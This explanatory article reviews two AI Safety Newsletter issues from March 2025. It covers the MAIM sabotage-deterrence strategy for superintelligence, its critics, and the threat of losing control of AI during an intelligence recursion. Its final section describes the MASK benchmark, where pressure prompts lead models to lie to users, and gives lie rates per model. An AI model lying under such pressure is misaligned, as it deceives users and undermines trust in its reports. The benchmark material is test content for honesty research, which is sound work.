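# The AI Safety Newsletter in March 2025: Superintelligence Strategy and AI Deterrence

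## What the newsletters reported and how AI deterrence is meant to work

The *AI Safety Newsletter* is a free publication of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the risks of artificial intelligence and advocates policies to reduce them. It covers new papers, company announcements and government decisions for readers without a technical background. CAIS published two issues in March 2025, #49 on 6 March and #50 on 31 March. The month's main story was a strategy for dealing with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The strategy rests on the prediction that states will deter one another from building it by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

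The *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had two main stories, both about CAIS's own work. One summarised the strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. At the time, Hendrycks was the director of CAIS and a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. The other presented MASK, a test that CAIS and Scale AI built to check whether AI models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The issue is a good guide to what the three men meant, but it contains no outside criticism of either piece of work, so it is little help in judging how well their case stands up.

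The lead story in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* covered what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wanted from the White House's planned AI Action Plan. A second story described OpenAI research on catching misbehaviour in AI models by monitoring the reasoning they write out before they answer. The links at the end included the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

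### The threats, and the strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors group advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because it has valuable civilian uses but could cause a catastrophe in some hands. They begin with rivalry between states. A state with sole command of superintelligence could use it for weapons research and might gain a strategic monopoly, the power to dominate all other states, including nuclear-armed ones. Nuclear powers are hard to dominate today because each could still strike back after an attack. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said AI could change this by making the oceans transparent enough to find an enemy's missile submarines, or by producing a missile defence that works.

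Terrorists are a separate problem, because threats do not reliably deter them. An AI with expert skill in virology or hacking would bring attacks within reach of small groups that lack the expertise today. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway as one example. A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) argued that the attack instead suggests how impractical such weapons are, since the group had spent a long time on nerve gas and killed 13 people. The objection has some force for chemical weapons, but less for an engineered virus, which spreads by itself.

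The remaining threat is that nobody controls the system. *Superintelligence Strategy* links this threat to what it calls an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. On the podcast, Hendrycks said that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, while a developer with one AI that did research well could run 100,000 copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why human supervision might lapse. Hendrycks added that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he described as the three most cited AI researchers, all think people might lose control of such a process.

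*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three policies that had already been proposed by early 2025. The hands-off strategy places no restrictions on developers, chips or models, in order to encourage innovation. It does nothing to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists or to prevent a reckless recursion. A moratorium would halt development, either immediately or when tests reveal hazardous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would comply, because armed forces want those abilities and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

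"Superintelligence Strategy" argues most strongly against the monopoly strategy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme to reach human-level general AI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks argues that nobody could do this secretly today. Satellites would detect the enormous datacenter, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared to a desert site. The strategy would then depend on China waiting for America either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI, and he sees no reason to think China would wait.

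"Superintelligence Strategy" instead proposes combining deterrence between the great powers with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is for actors whom deterrence cannot reach, and it has three parts. Compute security means tracking the specialised chips that supply AI's computing power, through ownership records, inspections and location checks, and stopping smugglers from moving them. Information security means guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. AI security means safeguards that detect and refuse malicious use, just as DNA synthesis companies refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China could cooperate on much of this, because neither gains if terrorists acquire such tools.

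The paper's proposals on competitiveness cover chip making, military adoption and law. By Hendrycks's account, Western-allied countries add more than 90% of the value in the AI chip supply chain, but the chain ends in Taiwan, and a Chinese invasion or blockade would wipe out America's main advantage. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore recommends building chip factories at home. It also recommends that armed forces adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command and control. For AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, it proposes legal duties adapted from those that bind people: to take reasonable care, to serve the interests of the person they act for, and not to lie.

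### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the deterrence part of its strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which any state that tries to gain AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

1. A state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control of it.
2. If the state keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If it loses control, everyone is in danger, the rivals included.
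3. The rivals can see the project coming and can disrupt it before it succeeds.
4. Each state knows this about the others, and so holds back from a bid that it expects to fail.

Much of the argument's appeal is that governments can accept it without agreeing on whether engineers will be able to control superintelligence. Whichever outcome a government expects, it has reason to fear a rival's project if it believes somebody could build superintelligence soon.

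Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had made much of this case three months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argued that if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments understand this, as people who want America to race assume, then a race invites war. Rivals could keep pace by stealing from the American project if their spies could get into it, but they would have a reason to attack if the spies were shut out. America could escape the danger only if its adversaries had not grasped the stakes, if it could hide its progress, or if the adversaries thought they were likely enough to win the race themselves.

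The two papers propose different remedies. Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do, since holding back gets it 10 rather than 2 if the other holds back, and racing gets it 1 rather than 0 if the other races. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that states need an agreement they can verify. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who thank Katzke in their acknowledgements, rely on the threat of sabotage instead. In the same game, that threat takes away the 2 that a state could hope to get by racing alone.

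Can rivals really disrupt such a project? Hendrycks and a CAIS colleague, Adam Khoja, defended this step at more length six months later. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most labs is lax, they add, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix some of this, but slowly and at a heavy cost to its competitiveness. (Their essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits.)

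Superintelligence Strategy describes an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mild and covert to severe and open. States would start with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters and finally wider hostilities beyond AI. The paper calls any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack. Hendrycks expects the lower rungs to be enough, and told the podcast's host that physical strikes would be "pretty needless".

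### Keeping the standoff stable

In such a standoff, a government might mistake a rival's routine research for a bid for dominance, or a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. To help prevent these mistakes, the paper recommends that states explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance and discuss their red lines, the actions that will trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion is the clearest candidate for a red line. Tying the threat to that one practice would also give developers a reason to choose safer methods.

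Hendrycks also argues that states should build large datacenters far from cities. He borrows the idea from nuclear planners, who came to favour targeting military bases over populations. If a datacenter is near a city and shares its power supply, sabotaging the datacenter becomes an attack on civilians.

The least intuitive recommendation is that states should leave their AI projects exposed. A country that fortified its most advanced AI work would signal that it meant to finish the work, and would leave its rivals with only the harsher options. Hendrycks extends the point to secrecy. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, he recommends security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, and considers security against a superpower far harder and less important. He went further on the podcast, saying that secrecy that even a superpower couldn't breach would make things less stable.

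This is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation plan, because the model weights must be out of terrorists' reach while the project around them stays open to foreign intelligence services. Both are possible in principle, since states are much better at spying than terrorists are, but only a narrow range of security levels would achieve both. A service that can watch a project can probably also steal its weights, and a rival that did so would catch up without having to sabotage anything.

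Inspections could eventually replace some spying. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could examine a rival's code and tell the inspecting side only whether it complies with the rules. Records of where chips are, which "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes mainly to stop smuggling, would also help show where anyone could run a very large project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* draws its precedent for deliberate exposure from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. The logic was that a country with a good shield might dare to strike first, whereas two countries open to retaliation would both be careful. Under MAIM, unfortified datacenters take the place of unshielded cities. A working missile shield is also one of the things Hendrycks fears superintelligence would produce. The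 parallel is limited, though, because the ABM Treaty was a formal agreement on a few large, visible installations, and it lasted only until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, which makes it easier to start but leaves nobody bound to keep it up.

### How MAIM differs from its neighbours

The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which a first strike would bring devastating retaliation. MAD works by threatening to make an attacker suffer after it strikes, which students of deterrence call deterrence by punishment. MAIM is closer to what they call deterrence by denial, making an act likely to fail, because the response is meant to stop a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not depend on a state's ability to strike back after an attack,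 and that it can work even when the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. They themselves compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same authors, blurs the distinction. It says America must make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", which is the language of MAD. Hendrycks told the podcast's host that he had chosen the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD.

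Under MAIM, companies keep competing without a treaty to halt development, and the threat applies only to projects that could upset the balance of power. Readers of Hendrycks's post noticed a resemblance to an earlier proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs and for governments willing to enforce it by airstrike on a rogue datacenter. But he wanted governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", because he thought superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. Hendrycks and his co-authors start from national interests and ask governments only to protect themselves.

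"Superintelligence Strategy" says in its list of questions and answers that it does not advocate attacks on other states' AI projects. The wording of its summary also softened. The version Hendrycks posted in March 2025 said that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the April 2025 version said that they "may threaten to sabotage" them. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, so the TIME op-ed urges America to expand its capacity for cyberattack and its surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes. The recommendation is to build these capabilities and let rivals know about them.

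### A forecast and a recommendation

The argument combines a prediction with a recommendation. It predicts that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence and that the threat will hold the rival back, and it says states should preserve that situation and make it safer. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the paper as a forecast of what great powers will do. CAIS's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, treated it as a recommendation. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "a call to action" and told policymakers to carry it out.

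The difference matters because either claim could be true without the other. Even if states really would sabotage one another's projects, replacing that situation with a treaty might be wiser than preserving it. And the policy might be worth adopting even if governments pay the matter no attention today. The authors move between the two claims, sometimes within a few lines. Their op-ed predicts that MAIM will become the default and then lists what America must do "for this to work". The moderator who featured Hendrycks's post on the forum LessWrong admired the paper's candour but complained of this habit, and felt that the authors presented what they wanted as inevitable in the hope of making it so.

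Hendrycks was more careful in conversation, telling Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later and that he did not think China was paying attention to the idea yet. In March 2025, then, the descriptive claim was a prediction about how governments would behave once they took superintelligence seriously, not a report of what they were already doing. Hendrycks and Khoja later separated the two claims more clearly than the original paper had. They argued that the race itself creates the urge to sabotage, whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that their proposals (escalation ladders, red lines, inspection) are meant to make that urge less dangerous.

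Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last for good. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. The original paper describes a way out in which several states jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, with little tolerance for risk and with terms for sharing the benefits agreed beforehand. Rivals would then have less reason to sabotage it, because they would be watching it from the inside and would own part of the result. Hendrycks said on the podcast that this would come "much later on".

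## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

In December 2025 Delaney reduced the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to three premises, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the likely saboteur. The first is that China expects the Communist Party to fall, or China to cease to be a great power, if the United States alone has superintelligence. The second is that China therefore attacks American AI projects. The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. The roles could be reversed, and Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason to attack than China, since it cannot compete in AI any other way. Critics had already disputed each premise by September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja replied to them. Their replies are stronger on the first premise than on the other two.

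### A decisive lead

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They wrote that progress from 2022 to 2025 had been steady and that China was only about six months behind. If China fell further behind, it could probably steal the model weights. Its nuclear forces might also survive anything a superintelligence could do to them.

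Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research, could turn a few months' lead into an enormous one. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that pace, a rival six months behind would lack what used to be five years of research. An unnamed commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly argued that the gap in capability matters more than the gap in time. On this view, stealing a rival's weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it closes the gap.

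This is a good answer to the point about steady progress, which tells us little about what would happen once AI ran the research alone. But a large lead in AI would not by itself let a country dominate its rivals. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, could give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a single strike. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its control systems off any network, and the attacker cannot rehearse the attack. Even a near-perfect missile shield would only push the other side towards smuggling bombs in or releasing them from underwater drones near ports.

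Hendrycks and Khoja reply only in general terms that a state with sole access to superintelligence would invent and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else. Fearon's argument is more concrete, but it depends on what people can foresee today.

Deterrence depends more on what China expects from AI than on what AI will actually do. The evidence about those expectations is thin and mostly unfavourable to MAIM. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spies need little reason to watch a rival's technology, and that Chinese analysts are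 presumably as alert as American ones. They are probably right about analysts, but alert analysts are weak evidence that China's leaders would decide their survival is at stake.

China may not notice very fast progress until it is too late, and slow progress may never give America a decisive lead. Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70%.

### Red lines and what a rival can see

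A frightened government still has to know when to act. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), used the literature on deterrence to draw up a checklist. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) For deterrence to work, he says, seven things must hold:

1. The other state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
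3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Others believe that it is able to carry out its threat.
5. Others believe that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other state stands to gain.
7. The other state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on the first three. Hendrycks's preferred red line is a recursion, which is about the last point at which anyone could react. The step from AI that writes software on its own to AI that can disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often add abilities after the main training run, so a foreign intelligence service would find prediction even harder. A state could also advance by small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

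He also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use the threat of sabotage to gain the right to inspect one another's projects. But a state needs inspections, or an equally good substitute, to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO airspace. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would. In another chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Karl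 Mueller of the research organisation RAND adds that an opponent can use a precise line to judge how close it may safely come.

In all these examples, the uncertainty is about the response. When a grid fails or a jet crosses a border, everyone knows that something has happened. But a rival might not know that an intelligence recursion had begun, and making the threat of sabotage vaguer would not help the rival detect it.

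So deterrence depends heavily on how well each side can see the other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, compute and datacenters are unreliable measures of progress because they don't reveal better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to build than its American rivals. Arnold describes two possible mistakes. America might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might miss a new model design and fail to respond at all. If each side fears missing an advance more than attacking a harmless project, and knows that the other does too, both have a reason to strike early.

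Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race, whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. That is a fair defence of their recommendations, which include inspections and regular talks, but it does not support the forecast, because a state cannot deter a project it does not know about.

The line has become harder to see in 2026. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading labs, so they are approaching full automation gradually, as Abecassis expected. The last steps could take place in the same buildings and on the same chips as the earlier ones.

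But a recursion with many thousands of AI researchers would need a great deal of compute, so a rival would at least know which sites to watch. A spy with access to a lab's internal messages would know far more than someone watching the buildings, so a recursion might be visible from inside a lab but not from a satellite. In that case MAIM would work only if labs stayed easy to penetrate, which gives its proponents another reason to worry about secrecy.

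### The will to attack

China might see the line crossed and still do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney note that America said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Training an AI model is also ordinary business at present, and firing missiles at a datacenter to stop it would be far outside accepted conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is true, but governments changed their minds about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, and MAIM would require a similar change before anything comparable has happened.

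Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to still expect some sabotage. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. Even the threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, since it could be quite willing to sacrifice its own AI sector to cripple the leader's. But attacks small enough to hide also tend to do less damage. And China might not want to stop America. It could let American companies go first, steal the results and count on being better at using them.

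Delaney gives the second premise about 60%, and counts it as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months.

Mueller had been more critical in March 2025, when he, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr published RAND's first response to MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates their main objections. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The first objection is weaker if the most advanced training happens at a few huge sites, as Hendrycks and Khoja say it does, because a saboteur could then ignore most of the targets. It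 is stronger if developers can move the work elsewhere after an attack.

### Stopping a project or delaying it

Rehman and his co-authors also argued that a credible threat might still fail to deter. In the passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they reason that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. If it keeps going, it at least has a chance of success.

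A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how effective the sabotage would have to be. Let *G* be what a state gains if its project succeeds and *C* what the race costs it. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *L* any further punishment that comes with it. If holding back is worth nothing either way, the state races when

(1 − *s*)*G* > *C* + *sL*

The state therefore races when *s* is below (*G* − *C*) / (*G* + *L*). With *G* = 100 and *C* = 10, sabotage that merely stops the project (*L* = 0) deters only if its chance of success is above 0.9. If the attackers also impose a punishment of 100 (*L* = 100), a chance above 0.45 is enough.

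Fear of the rival makes deterrence harder. Suppose the state thinks it would lose 50 by holding back, because the other side would probably get there first. With no added punishment, it now races even if sabotage is certain to succeed, since losing 10 to sabotage is better than losing 50 by holding back. With a punishment of 100, the chance that sabotage succeeds has to exceed 0.7 to deter it. An agreement that restrains both sides would therefore make the threat of sabotage more effective.

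The example also assumes that sabotage ends the project. If sabotage only delays the project, and the state can still collect 80 of the 100 afterwards, even the certainty of sabotage does not deter the state without punishment.

The available evidence suggests that sabotage would delay AI projects. Abecassis notes that developers watch training closely and can go back to the last good copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both carried on more slowly, though he admits that the sample is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that algorithms and chips would keep improving even if the big datacenters were sabotaged, until developers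 no longer needed such large sites to pass today's frontier. They also think developers might use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a state could keep repeating its sabotage.

There are also reasons to think the threat could deter. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden faults in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might leave the American armed forces unwilling to rely on them. A delay can also matter more than its length suggests. If America's lead is six months and a recursion would multiply it, a six-month delay lets China draw level before the recursion starts, but only if America is not delaying China by just as much.

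Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful against a state determined to race even if sabotage didn't stop its project, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and would have less left for research. This claim is reasonable, but much weaker than the original one, that no state would dare to try.

If sabotage alone is not reliable enough, a state will be tempted to add punishment, which means attacking targets outside the project, such as power grids, other industries or military bases. This raises the risk of war. A government can keep quiet about a lost training run, but if its citizens lose electricity, it will face demands to retaliate, and it can't be sure that the attack isn't the start of an invasion. To make its threat credible, the attacker also has to prepare visibly for a wider conflict beforehand. Abecassis concludes that MAIM probably wouldn't work without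 such threats, but that they would make it much less stable.

Delaney thinks America might back down under such a threat, since American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return. But American leaders might see concessions as weakness, or dismiss the threats as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which America promises massive retaliation, fortifies its datacenters and hides its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. Delaney gives the third premise about a 60% chance of being true.

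### What Delaney's estimate measures

Delaney gives each figure on the assumption that the earlier premises hold, so he can multiply them to get about 0.25 (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). Changing any one of the figures noticeably changes the result.

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| Delaney's own (0.7, 0.6, 0.6) | 25% |
| First premise at 0.9 | 32% |
| First premise at 0.5 | 18% |
| Second or third premise at 0.8 | 34% |
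| Second or third premise at 0.4 | 17% |
| All three higher by 0.1 | 39% |
| All three lower by 0.1 | 15% |

If all three premises are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 80% for the result to be more likely than not.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. He treats whether MAIM would prevent superintelligence or keep the peace for years as separate questions. But the figure doesn't quite fit his description, because the second premise already requires a six-month delay. The first two premises alone give a 42% chance of that delay, and the third adds the condition that America gives in. The figure also excludes MAIM's greatest success, a threat so convincing that America never races and China never attacks, because the second premise would then be false. The 25% is best read as a rough chance that China attacks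 and does serious damage, and that America then gives in.

### Other strategies

Abecassis would keep deterrence but draw the red lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large datacenters. Other states can see factories and datacenters, and can disrupt them long before anyone is close to superintelligence. A major drawback is that this approach aims to forestall advanced AI altogether, which would delay its benefits. Better algorithms are a problem here too, because a fixed limit on compute permits increasingly capable models as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

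Mazarr wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes dispersing and fortifying AI infrastructure and protecting society against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) also favours a more resilient AI sector, along with the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant neither to win the AI race nor to slow it.

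Both RAND proposals recommend the fortification that Hendrycks and his co-authors consider provocative. The two sides disagree because they expect superintelligence to arrive in different ways. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with no moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. If he is right, a preventive attack would gain little and resilience is the safer choice. But if a recursion can produce an overwhelming lead within months, a promise not to interfere would require the weaker state to do nothing while it could still act. Resilience would also be of little help against a rival that lost control of its own system.

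A negotiated slowdown is the remaining possibility. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider international cooperation essential. They think deterrence would at best help temporarily, and might buy time for safety research. They are unsure whether it would reduce the danger overall, because states in such a standoff would have reason to build AI systems that seek power over an enemy, and those systems might be harder to control.

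## Measuring whether AI models lie: the MASK benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues propose legal duties for AI agents, including a duty not to lie. It covers overt lies, but not omissions or puffery (ordinary sales exaggeration). They consider it practical because people can test AI systems for overt lies. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), which CAIS and Scale AI released in the same month as the strategy, is an attempt at such a test.

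### Honesty and accuracy

A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. One MASK item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model either knows this or wrongly believes that the rate was 4%:

| The model believes | The model says | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
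| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No |

In the last row the model tells the truth by accident, because it is trying to lie and has the facts wrong.

Older tests such as TruthfulQA check whether a model answers factual questions correctly. A model that knows more scores higher, but the tests don't show what it would say if it had a reason to lie. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, notes that a very knowledgeable model could get a perfect score and still be willing to deceive its users.

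### How the test works

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, with the intention that the listener accept it as true. Applying this definition requires knowing what a model believes, so the paper treats a model as believing whatever it says consistently when nobody gives it a reason to lie.

The benchmark has 1,500 items, of which 500 are private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Each is built around a proposition whose truth the testers know. The procedure has four steps:

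1. The testers ask the model a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions. If those answers fit too, they credit the model with a belief.
2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a pressure prompt, which supplies a reason to say something false. The pressure often comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user arrives.
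3. A second language model reads the answers and extracts what each one implies about the proposition.
4. If the statement under pressure matches the belief, the model was honest. If the two conflict, it lied. If it dodged the question, or had no stable belief, the testers record neither.

The poverty item can illustrate the scoring, with invented answers. A model gives 11.4% all three times it is asked neutrally, and its answers to the related questions agree. It then receives a pressure prompt to write a speech for a politician who says that poverty has almost vanished. If the speech puts the rate at 4%, the model has lied. If the speech gives no figure, the model has evaded. If the model's neutral answers had varied between 9% and 13%, nothing in the speech could count as a lie.

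In the largest group of private items, 27% of the total, the system prompt states certain facts and encourages the model to misrepresent them to the user. These items need no belief questions, since the facts are in the prompt. Others test whether a model will lie about widely known facts, invent statistics, or stick to a falsehood it has already told. The rest have it continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. Contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results show how often models lie when skilled people push them to, which is probably much more often than in ordinary use.

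The main honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of items on which the model did not lie. This share includes items on which the model evaded the question or showed no clear belief.

### The results in March 2025

Ren and colleagues say they tested 30 models, although their full table has 32 rows. These four give an idea of the range, in percentages of items:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
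|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 |

The Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that no model "maintained honesty in more than 50% of cases". This is correct, since the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was honest in 47.6% of cases. But only Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3 lied on more than half the items, joined by DeepSeek R1 in another version of the paper's figures, so the statement does not mean that every model lied at least half the time. On the paper's own honesty score, nearly every model was above 50%.

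That score can overstate the honesty of small models. Llama 3.2 1B, the very small model in the last row, has the highest honesty score of all 32 models, yet it gave an honest answer on only 14% of items. Small models pass the consistency checks less often, so they have fewer beliefs to contradict.

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but had lower honesty scores. The scoring complicates this finding, because a missing belief counts as a wrong answer for accuracy and as "not a lie" for honesty, which lowers small models' accuracy scores and raises their honesty scores. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, proposed counting only honest answers and lies. With that change, the correlation between accuracy and honesty weakened from −72% to −57%. The researchers replied that a similar check of their own, which dropped items where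 a model had no belief, gave much the same result. They kept evasions in the total because a model that always evades tells no lies of commission. They also wrote that they were not confident that honesty falls with scale, only that it does not improve, and their data supports this more modest claim.

A single run also understates how readily models lie. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted it as a lie if the model lied in any run, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%.

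The researchers tried two ways to make small Llama 2 models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores by 12.7 points for the 7B model and 11.0 for the 13B. For the second method, they compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, under honest and dishonest instructions. They then trained a small set of additional weights to push the activations towards the honest pattern, which raised the scores by 7.2 and 14.3 points, respectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later reported a larger gain from a related method on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were smaller on prompts about statistics, which were less like the examples used to develop the method.

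### Roles, orders and shifting beliefs

The definition of lying includes an intention to be believed, but the procedure only checks whether two answers conflict. An actor who claims on stage to be a king is not lying, and a model may likewise contradict itself because it is playing a part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, use a MASK item to make this point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to deceive anyone or is treating the prompt as an instruction to play a role. On LessWrong, where the newsletter was posted as *AISN #49*, a reader objected that more capable models might simply be better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies.

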